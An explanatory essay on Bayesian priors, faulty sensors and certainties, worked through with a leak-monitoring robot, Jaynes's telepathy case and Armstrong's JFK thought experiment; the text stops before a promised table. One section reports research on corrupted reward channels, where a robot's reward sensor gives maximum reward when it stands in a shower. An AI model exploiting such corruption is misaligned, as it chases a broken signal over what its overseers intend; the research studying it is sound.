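# Can a reasoning agent correct its own prior beliefs? Faulty priors, faulty sensors and beliefs held with certainty

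## Priors, sensors and certainty: what the question is

Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly an agent ought to believe things and how those strengths ought to change as evidence comes in. It represents the strength of a belief as a probability from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), so someone who is 80% confident that a train will be on time gives that belief a probability of 0.8. An agent here is anything that holds such probabilities and acts on them, whether a person or a robot. The name comes from Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 essay contains the core ideas.

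Every such agent needs a *prior*, the probabilities it holds before it sees a piece of evidence. A fixed rule then uses the evidence to turn the prior into a new set of probabilities, the *posterior*. Bayesians largely agree about the rule but much less about which prior to start with. An agent with a bad prior has only the evidence and the rule to correct it, and for some bad priors these are not enough. Can the agent then correct its own prior by some other means, and would it be right to?

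### Bayes' rule, and a robot that watches a tank

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two core norms. One is that the probabilities an agent gives to rival possibilities must not be negative and must sum to 1. An agent that breaks this norm is vulnerable to a Dutch Book, a set of bets that it considers fair individually but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose it gives 0.75 to a claim and 0.30 to the claim's denial. It will then pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is false. It spends $105 and collects exactly $100 whether or not the claim is true. Some Bayesians find this too practical a reason for a norm about belief, and argue instead that incoherent probabilities are bound to be less accurate than some coherent alternative.

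The other norm is *conditionalization*. When evidence E arrives, the agent drops every possibility that conflicts with E to zero, and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. The survivors keep their ratios: a possibility that was twice as probable as another stays twice as probable. In symbols, the new probability of a hypothesis H is its old probability given E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

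The probability of H and E together equals P(E | H) × P(H), so the same rule can take the form that bears Bayes' name:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, P(H | E) is the posterior, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a robot watches a tank for leaks. Its prior probability of a leak is 0.01. It cannot see into the tank, so it relies on a gauge. A working gauge reads "leak" with probability 0.9 if there is a leak and 0.1 if there is none. The gauge has a 0.01 probability of being stuck, in which case it always reads "leak". We assume that leaks and stuck gauges do not cause each other. The figures for the gauge make up the robot's *sensor model*, which is the set of probabilities the robot assigns to each reading in each state of the world, including states in which the sensor is broken.

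One evening the gauge reads "leak". The world could be in any of four states, and for each one the robot multiplies the state's prior probability by the probability of a "leak" reading in that state. The four products sum to 0.11692, which is P(E), and dividing each product by P(E) gives the posteriors.

| State of the world | Prior | Probability of a "leak" reading | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
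| Leak, gauge working | 0.0099 | 0.9 | 0.00891 | 0.076 |
| Leak, gauge stuck | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.00010 | 0.001 |
| No leak, gauge working | 0.9801 | 0.1 | 0.09801 | 0.838 |
| No leak, gauge stuck | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.00990 | 0.085 |

The probability of a leak has risen from 0.01 to about 0.077. That is a large increase, but the probability is still low because leaks are rare and false alarms are more common. The probability that the gauge is stuck has also risen, from 0.01 to about 0.086.

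The same answer can be reached more quickly with the *Bayes factor*, the number of times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Allowing for the gauge to be either working or stuck, the robot expects a "leak" reading with probability 0.901 if there is a leak and 0.109 if there is not, so the Bayes factor is about 8.3. Multiplying the prior odds of a leak, 1 to 99, by 8.3 gives roughly 1 to 12.

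### What can be wrong

The most probable explanation in the table, with a posterior of 0.838, is that the tank is sound and the gauge is working but has given one of its ordinary false alarms. If something is wrong, there are three places to look.

This tank may really have a leak, even though leaks are rare and the robot was right to think so. Or the gauge may be broken. The robot's table has rows for both cases, and both become more probable when the gauge reads "leak". Further evidence can help the robot tell them apart.

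Or the prior may be bad. Suppose one tank in five of this make leaks, and the builders copied the prior of 0.01 from the manual of a sturdier make. With a prior of 0.2, the same reading would have taken the robot to about 0.67, and it would have called an engineer. No row of the table represents this mistake, because the rows are possible states of the tank and the gauge, and the prior assigns probabilities to those rows.

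A faulty sensor therefore differs in kind from a faulty prior, though the two are easy to confuse. A stuck gauge is a fact about the world, just as a leak is. If the builders had forgotten that gauges can stick, the fault would be in the robot's sensor model, which is part of its prior in the broad sense because the robot brings it to the evidence. After one reading, the omission would make little difference (the robot would put the probability of a leak at 0.083 instead of 0.077). But the robot could never suspect that its gauge was stuck, however oddly the gauge behaved.

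There is also some doubt about what makes a prior "bad", which is one form of what Bayesians call the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, meaning roughly one that obeys the probability rules. On their view, the robot with the wrong manual was unlucky to start at 0.01, but not irrational. Objective Bayesians require more, usually that an agent spread its probability evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to. An even spread over "leak" and "no leak" would start the robot at 0.5, and a single reading would then raise that to about 0.89. So three coherent robots with the same gauge and the same reading can end at 0.077, 0.67 and 0.89. Calling any of their priors a mistake requires a standard beyond coherence, such as the true frequency of leaks, how the prior came about, or a rule about even spreads, and Bayesians disagree about which to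 use.

### Two senses of "prior"

The word "prior" has two uses, and much confusion about whether a prior can change comes from conflating them. As Ye points out in *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*, "prior" sometimes means the degree of belief an agent held just before receiving a given piece of evidence. At other times it means a hypothetical set of probabilities that serves as the agent's standard for evidence. The agent's beliefs at any moment are then these probabilities conditioned on its evidence.

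If "prior" means the belief held just before some evidence, the robot gets a new prior with every reading. Its prior was 0.01 before the evening's reading. If another reading comes an hour later, its prior for that one is 0.077, the posterior from the evening's reading. Neither number can change afterwards, simply because nobody can alter what the robot believed in the past.

A standing standard includes more than a starting probability for leaks. It also determines whether any piece of evidence will raise or lower the agent's confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of a field researcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Coherence does not settle whether she should now be more confident that the next raven will be black. Some coherent priors make her more confident, some leave her confidence unchanged, and some make her less confident with every black raven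 she sees. Someone with a prior of that last kind would break no rule of probability, and would see nothing in the ravens that counted against her way of interpreting them.

Standards of this kind can change. The robot could replace the 0.01 in its standing prior with 0.2 and recalculate what last evening's reading supports. Its probability of a leak would rise from 0.077 to 0.67 without any new reading from the gauge. Correcting a prior, as opposed to updating it, means making a change of this kind.

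*Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* (Meacham) surveys the theories that build on such a function. All of them require an agent's beliefs at any time to equal its ur-prior conditioned on the evidence it has at that time, but they differ over what an ur-prior is. It might be the set of probabilities with which the agent actually began, which can't change afterward. Or it might represent the agent's evidential standards, which could change. These distinctions matter only once something has gone wrong. A robot that never forgets a reading, never miscalculates and never changes its standards reaches the same posterior whether it updates on one reading at a time or returns to its ur-prior and conditions on all the readings together.

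Ye argues against a widely held norm that a rational agent does not change its prior without new evidence. Conditionalization seems to imply this norm. Bayesians usually treat the absence of new evidence as the limiting case in which the agent learns a logical truth. A logical truth rules out no possibility, so the scaling factor is 1 and every probability stays the same. An agent that changes its beliefs only by conditionalization will never replace 0.01 with 0.2 in its standing prior, whatever the manual for the right make of tank contains. If it reads that manual, it can raise its probability of a leak, but only as far as its existing standard gives the manual weight.

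### Why 0 and 1 never move

That is usually tolerable, because evidence can make up for a poor number. Two numbers are exceptions. Suppose P(H) = 0. "H and E" cannot be more probable than H alone, so for any evidence E with a probability above zero,

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0

Conditionalization also "makes certainties permanent", as Meacham puts it, because the denial of a hypothesis with probability 1 has probability 0 and stays there.

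Evidence can therefore raise a very small prior probability, but not a prior of zero. A robot that gave a leak one chance in a million would raise that to only about eight in a million after the first "leak" reading. A robot that gave a leak no chance at all would stay at zero after that reading and after any other evidence to which it gave a positive probability. Cromwell's rule is the advice to avoid this by keeping probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic.

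If the evidence itself has probability zero, the formula requires dividing by P(E) = 0, so it gives the agent no posterior. For example, a robot certain both that the tank is sound and that gauges never err would have no posterior after a "leak" reading.

Such certainties can come from ordinary conditionalization as well as from careless builders, because conditionalization gives probability zero to whatever conflicts with the evidence. A stuck gauge always reads "leak", so one reading of "no leak" lowers the probability that the gauge is stuck to exactly 0. This is the right conclusion about the gauge up to then. But the robot's sensor model has no state for a gauge that works today and jams tomorrow, so if that happens, the robot will never suspect it. In a simpler example from Meacham, an agent looks at an accurate clock and becomes certain that it is nine o'clock. A minute later, the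 agent ought to be certain that it is not nine o'clock, but conditionalization forbids the change.

### An agent that can rewrite itself

A person who notices a certainty like this one drops it. A robot could do something similar if it were a *self-modifying agent*, one that can rewrite its own program, including the part that stores its prior. The tank robot's memory holds the numbers 0.01, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 again. Updating uses these numbers without changing them. A self-modifying robot could also replace them, and it could overwrite a zero as easily as any other number.

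The robot is mechanically able to make the edit, and the usual defences of conditionalization don't clearly forbid it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the main arguments support the norm that if an agent has a plan for what to believe on learning E, the plan should be to conditionalize. That norm doesn't settle whether the agent must still carry out the plan when E arrives, and Bayesians disagree about this. The harder problem is that the robot needs a reason to type 0.2 rather than 0.3 or 0.0001, and it has to get that reason from what it already believes.

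This problem came up in the discussion below Stuart Armstrong's post *JFK was not assassinated*, which imagines an agent that gives probability zero to Kennedy's assassination. One participant said the problem was that the agent could change its beliefs only by Bayesian updating, which leaves a prior of zero unchanged. Someone replied by asking where the agent gets its priors, and whether it can acquire new ones or only reason forward from those it has. If it can only reason forward, they asked, is there a root prior from which all the others derive?

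Many priors, like the 0.077, are earlier posteriors and so come from evidence. Tracing them back leads to a prior that did not come from evidence, at least not from any that the agent itself took in. Another suggestion in the discussion was that an agent might backtrack as people do, undoing a chain of inference to repair a mistake. That would help with a certainty acquired along the way, but less with one that was there from the start. In either case, the agent must first judge which step was the mistake.

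Making the prior more elaborate also leaves the robot with a starting assumption it did not learn. The builders could give the robot a spread of probabilities over leak rates, with some weight on one tank in a hundred and some on one in five, and let it adjust the weights using the records of other tanks. The robot would then learn its figure for this tank and could keep correcting it. But the spread over leak rates would now be its prior, and any rate left out of it would have probability zero.

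Some of the questions this raises are matters of calculation. What evidence would the robot need to tell a leak from a stuck gauge? If it gives "no leak" probability 1 and the readings keep coming, what will it end up believing about the gauge, the engineer and everything else, and might its builders have a use for such a robot? Other questions concern what the robot has reason to do. If it learns that its 0.01 came from the wrong manual, does it have a reason to give the number up, when it must weigh that discovery using the prior in doubt? Would a robot that judges every alternative by its present prior ever choose a different one, and how could it pick the replacement? Perhaps the robot would be better off with no certainties, but it is unclear whether any agent can manage that, and how a robot that rules nothing out would decide whether to shut the valve.

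## How an agent finds and corrects a faulty sensor

The tank robot's model includes a stuck gauge as a possible state of the world, so the robot needs no separate mechanism for doubting its instruments. Further readings change the probability of a stuck gauge just as they change the probability of a leak. But the robot does need a prior over the ways the gauge might fail, and its conclusion can depend heavily on that prior.

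### Five "leak" readings in a row

After one "leak" reading, the robot puts the probability of a leak at 0.077 and of a stuck gauge at 0.086. Suppose every later reading is also "leak", and that a working gauge's errors are independent, so one false alarm does not make the next more likely.

After n such readings, a leaking tank with a working gauge has the weight 0.0099 × 0.9ⁿ, and a sound tank with a working gauge has 0.9801 × 0.1ⁿ. The two states with a stuck gauge keep their original weights of 0.0001 (leaking) and 0.0099 (sound), because a stuck gauge reads "leak" every time. Dividing each weight by the sum of all four gives the posteriors. The last column shows the probability of a leak for a robot whose builders forgot that gauges can stick.

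| "Leak" readings in a row | Leak | Gauge stuck | No leak, gauge working | Leak, if the model has no stuck gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.086 | 0.838 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.359 | 0.352 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.402 | 0.550 | 0.054 | 0.880 |
| 4 | 0.397 | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.631 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.264 | 0.743 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |
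| 50 | 0.015 | 0.995 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

The probability of a leak peaks at about 0.40 after three readings and then falls. At first, each "leak" reading cuts the weight of the false-alarm explanation by a factor of ten, which raises the probability of both a leak and a stuck gauge. By the third reading, false alarms are almost ruled out, and the two main explanations left are a leaking tank with a working gauge and a sound tank with a stuck one. A working gauge should miss a leak one time in ten, while a stuck gauge always reads "leak", so each further "leak" reading favours the stuck gauge by a Bayes factor of 10 to 9. These small factors multiply, and in the long run the robot becomes nearly certain that the gauge is stuck. Its probability of a leak then returns to 0.01, because a stuck gauge carries no information about the tank.

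If the sixth reading is "no leak", the probability of a leak rises from 0.375 to 0.985. A "no leak" reading on its own is evidence against a leak, but this one also shows that the gauge was not stuck, so the five "leak" readings before it become much stronger evidence.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in several settings. In one, a Roman pot dug up in Britain is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test looks for a trace element found in British clay and is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If every test is positive, the probability of a British origin rises to about 0.95 at the fifth test, then falls back towards 0.5 as testing continues.

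Their police line-up example works the same way. Using results from earlier experiments, they suppose that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assume that one line-up in a hundred is so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is this biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues suspect that these assumed rates of bias are too low. They compare their result with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if all 23 judges found him guilty. Their model gives the rule some statistical support, although real judges talk to one another, so their verdicts are not independent.

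A fault may also limit how far repetition can reduce the risk of error. The Rabin-Miller test, a common test for prime numbers, passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should bring the risk down to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could make the program pass every number, and extra rounds on the same machine would not reduce that risk. Gunn and colleagues estimate the probability of such an error at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ after a month of running, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk.

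The result also depends on what kind of fault the agent allows for. Suppose that a broken tank gauge reads "leak" at random half the time, instead of sticking. A broken gauge is then unlikely to give five "leak" readings in a row, so the probability of a leak after five such readings is 0.95. The same five readings therefore give a leak probability of 0.375, 0.95 or 0.998, depending on whether the robot assumes that gauges can stick, can give random readings or never break. The robot could give all three possibilities some weight and update the weights from the readings, but it would need a prior over the three.

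### When the reading itself is uncertain

In these calculations, the robot is certain of what the gauge read and only infers the state of the tank, so it can correct its belief about the tank if it discovers that the gauge is faulty. If it had recorded "the tank has a leak" as its evidence, it could never have taken that back, whatever it later discovered about the gauge.

Sometimes the reading is in doubt too. Say that condensation blurs the display, and a glance leaves the robot 80% confident that it shows "leak" and 20% confident that it shows "no leak". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The agent works out its posterior for each possible reading and averages these, using its new confidence in each reading as the weight:

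New P(leak) = 0.8 × P(leak | "leak" reading) + 0.2 × P(leak | "no leak" reading)

The probability of a leak is 0.077 after a "leak" reading and 0.001 after a "no leak" reading, so Jeffrey's rule gives 0.8 × 0.077 + 0.2 × 0.001, or about 0.062. If the robot were certain of one reading, the rule would reduce to ordinary conditionalization. Trpin describes Jeffrey's rule as the common prescription for uncertain evidence. A common defence of the rule is that an agent that updates in any other way is open to a dynamic Dutch book, a set of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss.

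Jeffrey's rule does not supply the 0.8, and the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has argued that this hides a problem. Suppose that the display signals a leak with a red lamp, and that a red work light in the room would make any lamp look red. Before the glance, whether the work light is on has no bearing on what the display shows, so the two are independent. They remain independent after the update because Jeffrey's rule leaves every probability conditional on a particular reading unchanged, a property called rigidity. If the robot then learned that the work light was on, it should clearly become less confident that the display showed "leak", but under Jeffrey's rule it would remain 80% confident.

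*Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* defends the rule by changing what goes into it. The glance should set probabilities for combinations of the reading and the possible fault. For example:

| | Work light off | Work light on |
|---|---|---|
| Display shows "leak" | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Display shows "no leak" | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The robot is still 80% confident of a "leak" reading. If it then finds the work light on, its confidence falls to 0.02 / 0.17, or about 0.12, roughly what it would have expected without looking.

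*Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* acknowledges a drawback of this defence. The four numbers come from outside the rule, so the rule explains less of how the robot learns from a glance. Under a rival rule from J. Dmitri Gallow, the robot considers what its evidence would be under each background theory, such as "the work light is on". In the simplest form of Gallow's rule, however, a glance cannot change the probability of the background theory, although seeing red ought to make a red light more probable. Gallow's second version is meant to avoid this problem. On any of these approaches, the robot can allow for the work light only if its model includes the light.

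### A clinic and a telepath

Suppose 1% of the women screened at a clinic have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it, so a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% probability of cancer. Now suppose every woman screened that day tests positive. If the clinic's model treats patients' results as independent and doesn't include the possibility of a broken machine, the first woman's probability of cancer stays at 7.8% no matter how many others test positive. The model treats the day's results as a possible but extremely unlikely coincidence.

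Suppose the clinic gives a probability of one in a thousand to a fault that makes every result positive. On an ordinary day this barely matters, lowering the first woman's probability of cancer from 7.8% to 7.7%. But after four positives in a row, the probability of the fault is about 0.90. After ten, it is practically 1, and the first woman's probability of cancer is back to 1%.

The clinic might suspect its prior instead. Perhaps these women came because their doctors had found lumps, so the 1% figure does not apply to them. But even if all of them had cancer, a working machine should miss one in five, and the chance of twenty positives in a row would be about 1.2%, while a machine with the fault would produce that run every time. Three positives would separate the two explanations much less clearly.

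The physicist E. T. Jaynes used similar reasoning to explain how people can rationally reject evidence that seems overwhelming. In *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory*, he examined experiments in which Gloria Stewart tried to identify cards by telepathy. She had a one in five chance of guessing each card, so chance would give about 7,420 hits in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. The published report gave her 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations higher. If the only alternative to chance is that she could get 25.36% of the cards right by telepathy, the Bayes factor in favour of telepathy is roughly 10¹³⁶. Jaynes put his prior for extrasensory perception at about one in ten billion, and a factor that large would still make him almost certain that she was telepathic.

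Yet Jaynes remained unconvinced. A reader sees only a report of the guesses, and mistakes in the records, a hidden mirror, selective reporting or fraud could have produced the same numbers. He grouped all of these under "deception", whether deliberate or not. If deception would produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy would, the score leaves the odds between them where the reader's prior put them. Someone who gives deception one chance in a thousand and telepathy one in ten billion will still favour deception by ten million to one. Further trials of the same kind would make chance even less credible, but they would not make telepathy more credible relative to deception.

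The suspicion was well founded. Samuel Soal, a British mathematician, ran the experiments. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, which gives the number of guesses as over 33,000, describes how Donald West and a colleague named Markwick later examined the surviving Stewart records. They concluded that most of the score sheets and nearly all of the guess sheets were modified copies, some with crude imitations of witnesses' signatures. They also found altered digits on the original score sheets. The evidence came from the ink, the paper and the marks that writing had pressed into the sheets underneath, and could not have come from the hit rate.

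A prior that makes people suspicious of a report can also mislead them. Jaynes points out that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed meteorites as folklore, until fragments from a fall in France in 1803 changed their minds. He and Larry Bretthorst met the same reaction when they claimed that a new method of signal analysis improved resolution by orders of magnitude. They eventually persuaded doubters by giving away the programs, so that people could try the method on data they chose themselves. In both cases, the error or dishonesty that people had suspected could not easily explain the new evidence.

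### When no data can find the fault

An agent may have no way to get evidence of that kind. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The reward the agent observes may differ from the true reward. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. The robot has to determine whether the shower is really that good or the sensor has failed.

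Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew from the start which world it was in. They prove that if any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret any agent could have. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

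With rewards between 0 and 1, the proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, where every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so whatever does well in one does badly in the other. In the shower example, the robot could bake cakes instead to be safe, but the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one. Similarly, in the tank example, a gauge that reads correctly on a leaking tank gives the same readings as a gauge that reads backwards on a sound tank.

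An agent can still do badly when only a few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can move freely. Their Bayesian agent treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, and its prior gives every possible world some probability. For almost any such prior, the agent's worst-case regret per step still approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. This happens because the agent sees a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state shows a high reward, nothing the agent observes in other states can provide evidence against it.

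The agent does much better if it can learn about a state from somewhere else, perhaps from a person's evaluation or by watching an expert. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from a place it knows to be safe. It can also learn them if it observes each reward from more than 2q places, of which at most q are corrupt, because a majority vote must be right. For example, three places are enough if at most one is corrupt.

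Worst-case regret is a demanding standard because it gives full weight to a world in which rewards are reversed, however improbable the agent considers that world. An agent with a good prior over faults might still do well in nearly every world it is likely to meet. But the theorem shows that this success has to come from the prior, because if all patterns of corruption are possible, the observations fit a world and its reversed version equally well. The safe place and the limit on corrupt places are also assumptions about faults.

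### Telling a bad sensor from a bad prior

A bad prior can make a good sensor look faulty. The robot with the wrong manual starts with a prior of 0.01 for a leak, when the right prior is 0.2. With the right prior, five "leak" readings give a 0.94 probability of a leak and a 0.08 probability that the gauge is stuck. With the wrong one, the same readings give a 0.375 probability of a leak and a 0.63 probability that the gauge is stuck. The robot therefore blames a gauge that is probably fine, and it can't detect the mistake from its arithmetic or the readings.

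Gunn and colleagues relate their work to the Duhem-Quine hypothesis, the idea that an experiment always tests several hypotheses together, including the assumption that the apparatus works. A surprising result means that at least one of these hypotheses is probably wrong, and the prior helps determine which one the experimenter blames. After an unsurprising result, the experimenter may stop looking for faults too soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes how Einstein and de Haas stopped looking for systematic errors in their measurement of the electron's gyromagnetic ratio once they had a value that matched their theory. Later measurements settled on a different value.

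The same entry discusses ways that physicists check their instruments, several of them from the philosopher Ian Hacking. One is to check a result with an independent instrument. Biologists trust the dense bodies they see in cells partly because they see the same pattern of dots in microscopes that work on quite different principles. After its five "leak" readings, the tank robot could consult a second gauge of the same design with its own wiring. If that gauge also reads "leak", the probability of a leak rises from 0.375 to 0.83. If it reads "no leak", the probability of a leak falls to 0.06, and the probability that the first gauge is stuck rises to 0.94. The second gauge must be independent, because if both gauges depend on a single circuit that can stick, agreement from the second is no better than a sixth reading from the first, and the probability of a leak falls from 0.375 to 0.35.

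The robot could also test its gauge on another tank that it knows is sound, much as physicists check a new spectrometer against the known lines of hydrogen. A reading of "no leak" there would show that the gauge is not stuck and raise the probability of a leak in the original tank to 0.998. A reading of "leak" would raise the probability of a stuck gauge to 0.94.

The robot could also intervene, which helps only if the competing hypotheses predict different results. Someone looking through a microscope can stain a cell and see whether the image changes as expected. Similarly, the robot could empty the tank, so that there is nothing left to leak, and see whether the gauge changes to "no leak". Opening a tap to create a small leak would be much less useful, because a working gauge would probably read "leak" and a stuck gauge certainly would.

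With these checks, the robot can usually distinguish a stuck gauge from a bad prior. A stuck gauge still reads "leak" on other tanks, disagrees with independent gauges and doesn't respond when the robot changes the state of the tank. If the prior for leaks is bad, gauges that have passed their checks keep finding leaks at an unexpected rate across many tanks, such as one in five when the robot expected one in a hundred. The robot may never detect that error from a single tank, since one leak is compatible with either rate.

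Checking the gauge can also make up for a poor prior about a particular tank. Once the gauge has read "no leak" on the reference tank, a robot that started with a leak prior of 0.01 and one that started with 0.2 are both more than 99% confident that the original tank leaks. But the check hasn't corrected the 0.01 prior, and the robot will apply it to the next tank unless its model lets it learn the leak rate from other tanks. A robot that started with a leak prior of zero would still be certain after the check that the original tank doesn't leak.

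All of these checks depend on further beliefs: that the reference tank is sound, that the second gauge does not share the first one's fault, that emptying the tank worked. Philosophers of science call a version of this problem the *experimenters' regress*, which *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* discusses. To know that an instrument works, an experimenter needs to know that it gives the right result, but may need a working instrument to find out what the right result is. The experimenter can start by calibrating the instrument on something already familiar, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that no combination of checks guarantees that a result is correct.

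Its entry also has an example of a fault that ordinary readings would not have revealed. In the search for weak neutral currents, a type of particle interaction, one experiment originally recorded an event only if it produced a high-energy muon, which neutral currents do not produce. The apparatus could have worked perfectly for years without recording a neutral current, and its data would have looked the same as if neutral currents did not exist. The experimenters changed the design only after others stressed to them that looking for neutral currents was important to theory.

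## What an agent does with a belief it cannot doubt

A robot that gives a leak a prior probability of zero will never believe there is a leak, whatever its gauge reads. After each reading, it still updates the probabilities of the explanations it has not ruled out. Evidence against the belief it cannot doubt, that there is no leak, therefore changes its other beliefs, sometimes drastically.

### One gauge, then two

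Suppose the robot is certain that the tank is sound, and the rest of its model stays the same. The gauge then either works (probability 0.99) or is stuck (0.01). After n "leak" readings in a row, these possibilities have relative weights of 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ and 0.01. The robot puts the probability of a stuck gauge at 0.09 after one reading, 0.50 after two, 0.91 after three and 0.999 after five. When it gave a leak a prior probability of 0.01, five readings raised the probability of a stuck gauge only to 0.63, because a leak could also explain them.

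The robot that started at 0.01 would also reach 0.999 if, in addition to the five readings, it learned for certain that the tank was sound. A prior of zero for a leak therefore works like evidence that nothing else can outweigh. The robot with that prior does its arithmetic correctly, and its conclusion about the gauge would be right if the tank really were sound.

The robot now checks its conclusion against a second gauge, which has its own 0.01 probability of being stuck. The builders also gave the robot a prior of 0.001 that someone has tampered with both gauges so that they always read "leak". Each gauge then gives five "leak" readings.

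Tampering makes these readings certain, so its weight stays at 0.001. Without tampering, each gauge has to produce five "leak" readings on a sound tank by itself. The probability of that is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁵, or about 0.01001, and for both gauges it is about 0.0001. So

P(tampering | ten "leak" readings) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

Nearly all of the remaining 0.09 is the probability that two gauges jammed separately. Given the same readings, a robot with a leak prior of 0.01 would assign a probability of 0.76 to a leak and 0.22 to tampering.

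Next, an engineer looks at the tank and reports a leak. Suppose an honest engineer mistakes a sound tank for a leaking one once in a thousand inspections, while a saboteur would have a one-in-ten chance of bribing her to report a leak. The probability the robot assigns to tampering rises to 0.999, and it becomes 99% sure that she took a bribe. The engineer is competent and her report is true, but its main effect is that the robot stops trusting her.

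Which belief the agent gives up depends on priors that would usually hardly matter. If the builders had given tampering a prior of 0.00001, then after the same ten readings the agent would have assigned a probability of 0.09 to tampering and 0.91 to two separate jams.

### An agent that denies Kennedy's assassination

The agent in Stuart Armstrong's thought experiment gives probability zero to anyone having assassinated John F. Kennedy. (Armstrong's interest was partly practical, since he was working on an AI "Oracle" designed to believe that nobody would read its answers.)

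At first the agent behaves absurdly. If it ran Kennedy's security in Dallas, it would send the Secret Service home before the shooting because it would be certain that he was safe. Just after the shooting, it would reject the evidence, concluding that the films were faked, the witnesses were deluded, and the body belonged to a twin or an actor. As the evidence accumulates, a single explanation for all of it becomes more probable than many separate ones, and the agent comes to believe in a vast conspiracy to hide that Kennedy survived. It would conclude that people who argue about which conspirators shot him are also part of this conspiracy, because they all agree that he was shot.

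The agent then tries to expose the conspiracy, but every line of inquiry fails and nobody confesses. It concludes that the conspirators are extraordinarily thorough and will presumably keep faking evidence, so it starts to expect that the next piece of evidence will also point to an assassination. By now its forecasts have begun to resemble everyone else's, although its explanation for them is far-fetched.

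If the agent keeps investigating, it comes to find even a perfect conspiracy less likely than a freak event, such as Lee Harvey Oswald firing and missing just as the president's head exploded from some unrelated natural cause. If that can happen, other miracles might too, so the agent looks for them and finds none. It probably concludes that there was one miracle, which cannot happen again and which no physics experiment can detect. From then on, it expects almost exactly what an ordinary agent expects.

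Armstrong added in the comments on his post that the error is greatest after a moderate amount of investigation. Denying the assassination makes little difference to most people. With a little investigation, the agent comes to believe in extremely efficient government conspiracies. With a lot, it believes in miracles generally, and only a massive investigation narrows this to one specific miracle. The middle stages are worse because those beliefs affect so much else. An agent that thinks the government can fake a president's death has reason to distrust official statistics, court records and other reported deaths, while one unrepeatable miracle gives it no reason to distrust anything else. The tank robot has reached the middle stage when it believes that its gauges were tampered with and the engineer was bribed.

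Armstrong tells this as a story and does not prove that it must end this way, though he says it will if the world is complex and random enough. The tank robot's world is simple enough to check.

### When the agent's forecasts recover

Suppose the tank leaks and the gauge works, so about nine readings in ten are "leak". After five "leak" readings from one gauge, the robot that cannot believe in a leak is nearly certain that the gauge is stuck, and it gives the next "leak" reading a probability of 0.999. Eventually the gauge reads "no leak". A stuck gauge cannot do that, so the robot must conclude that the tank is sound, the gauge works, and the earlier readings were false alarms. Its probability for each further "leak" reading drops to 0.1 and stays there forever, even though about nine readings in ten are still "leak".

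This robot has a misspecified model, meaning that the truth lies outside its prior's support (the hypotheses to which the prior gives more than zero probability). *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior in such cases ends up on the hypotheses in the support that are closest to the truth. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version of this result for models that a finite list of parameters can't describe.

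"Closest" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the true probability of a reading x, and q(x) is the probability that a hypothesis gives it, the divergence is

D(p, q) = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum runs over the possible readings. This measure matters because of how Bayesian updating works. Each reading multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by a Bayes factor, so the logarithms of those factors add up. In the long run, the average logarithm per reading is the difference between the two hypotheses' divergences. The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence, even if it is also badly wrong.

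The table applies this to a robot that is certain a tank is sound, when the tank is leaking and its gauge works. The last two rows list faults that the robot's builders might or might not have included.

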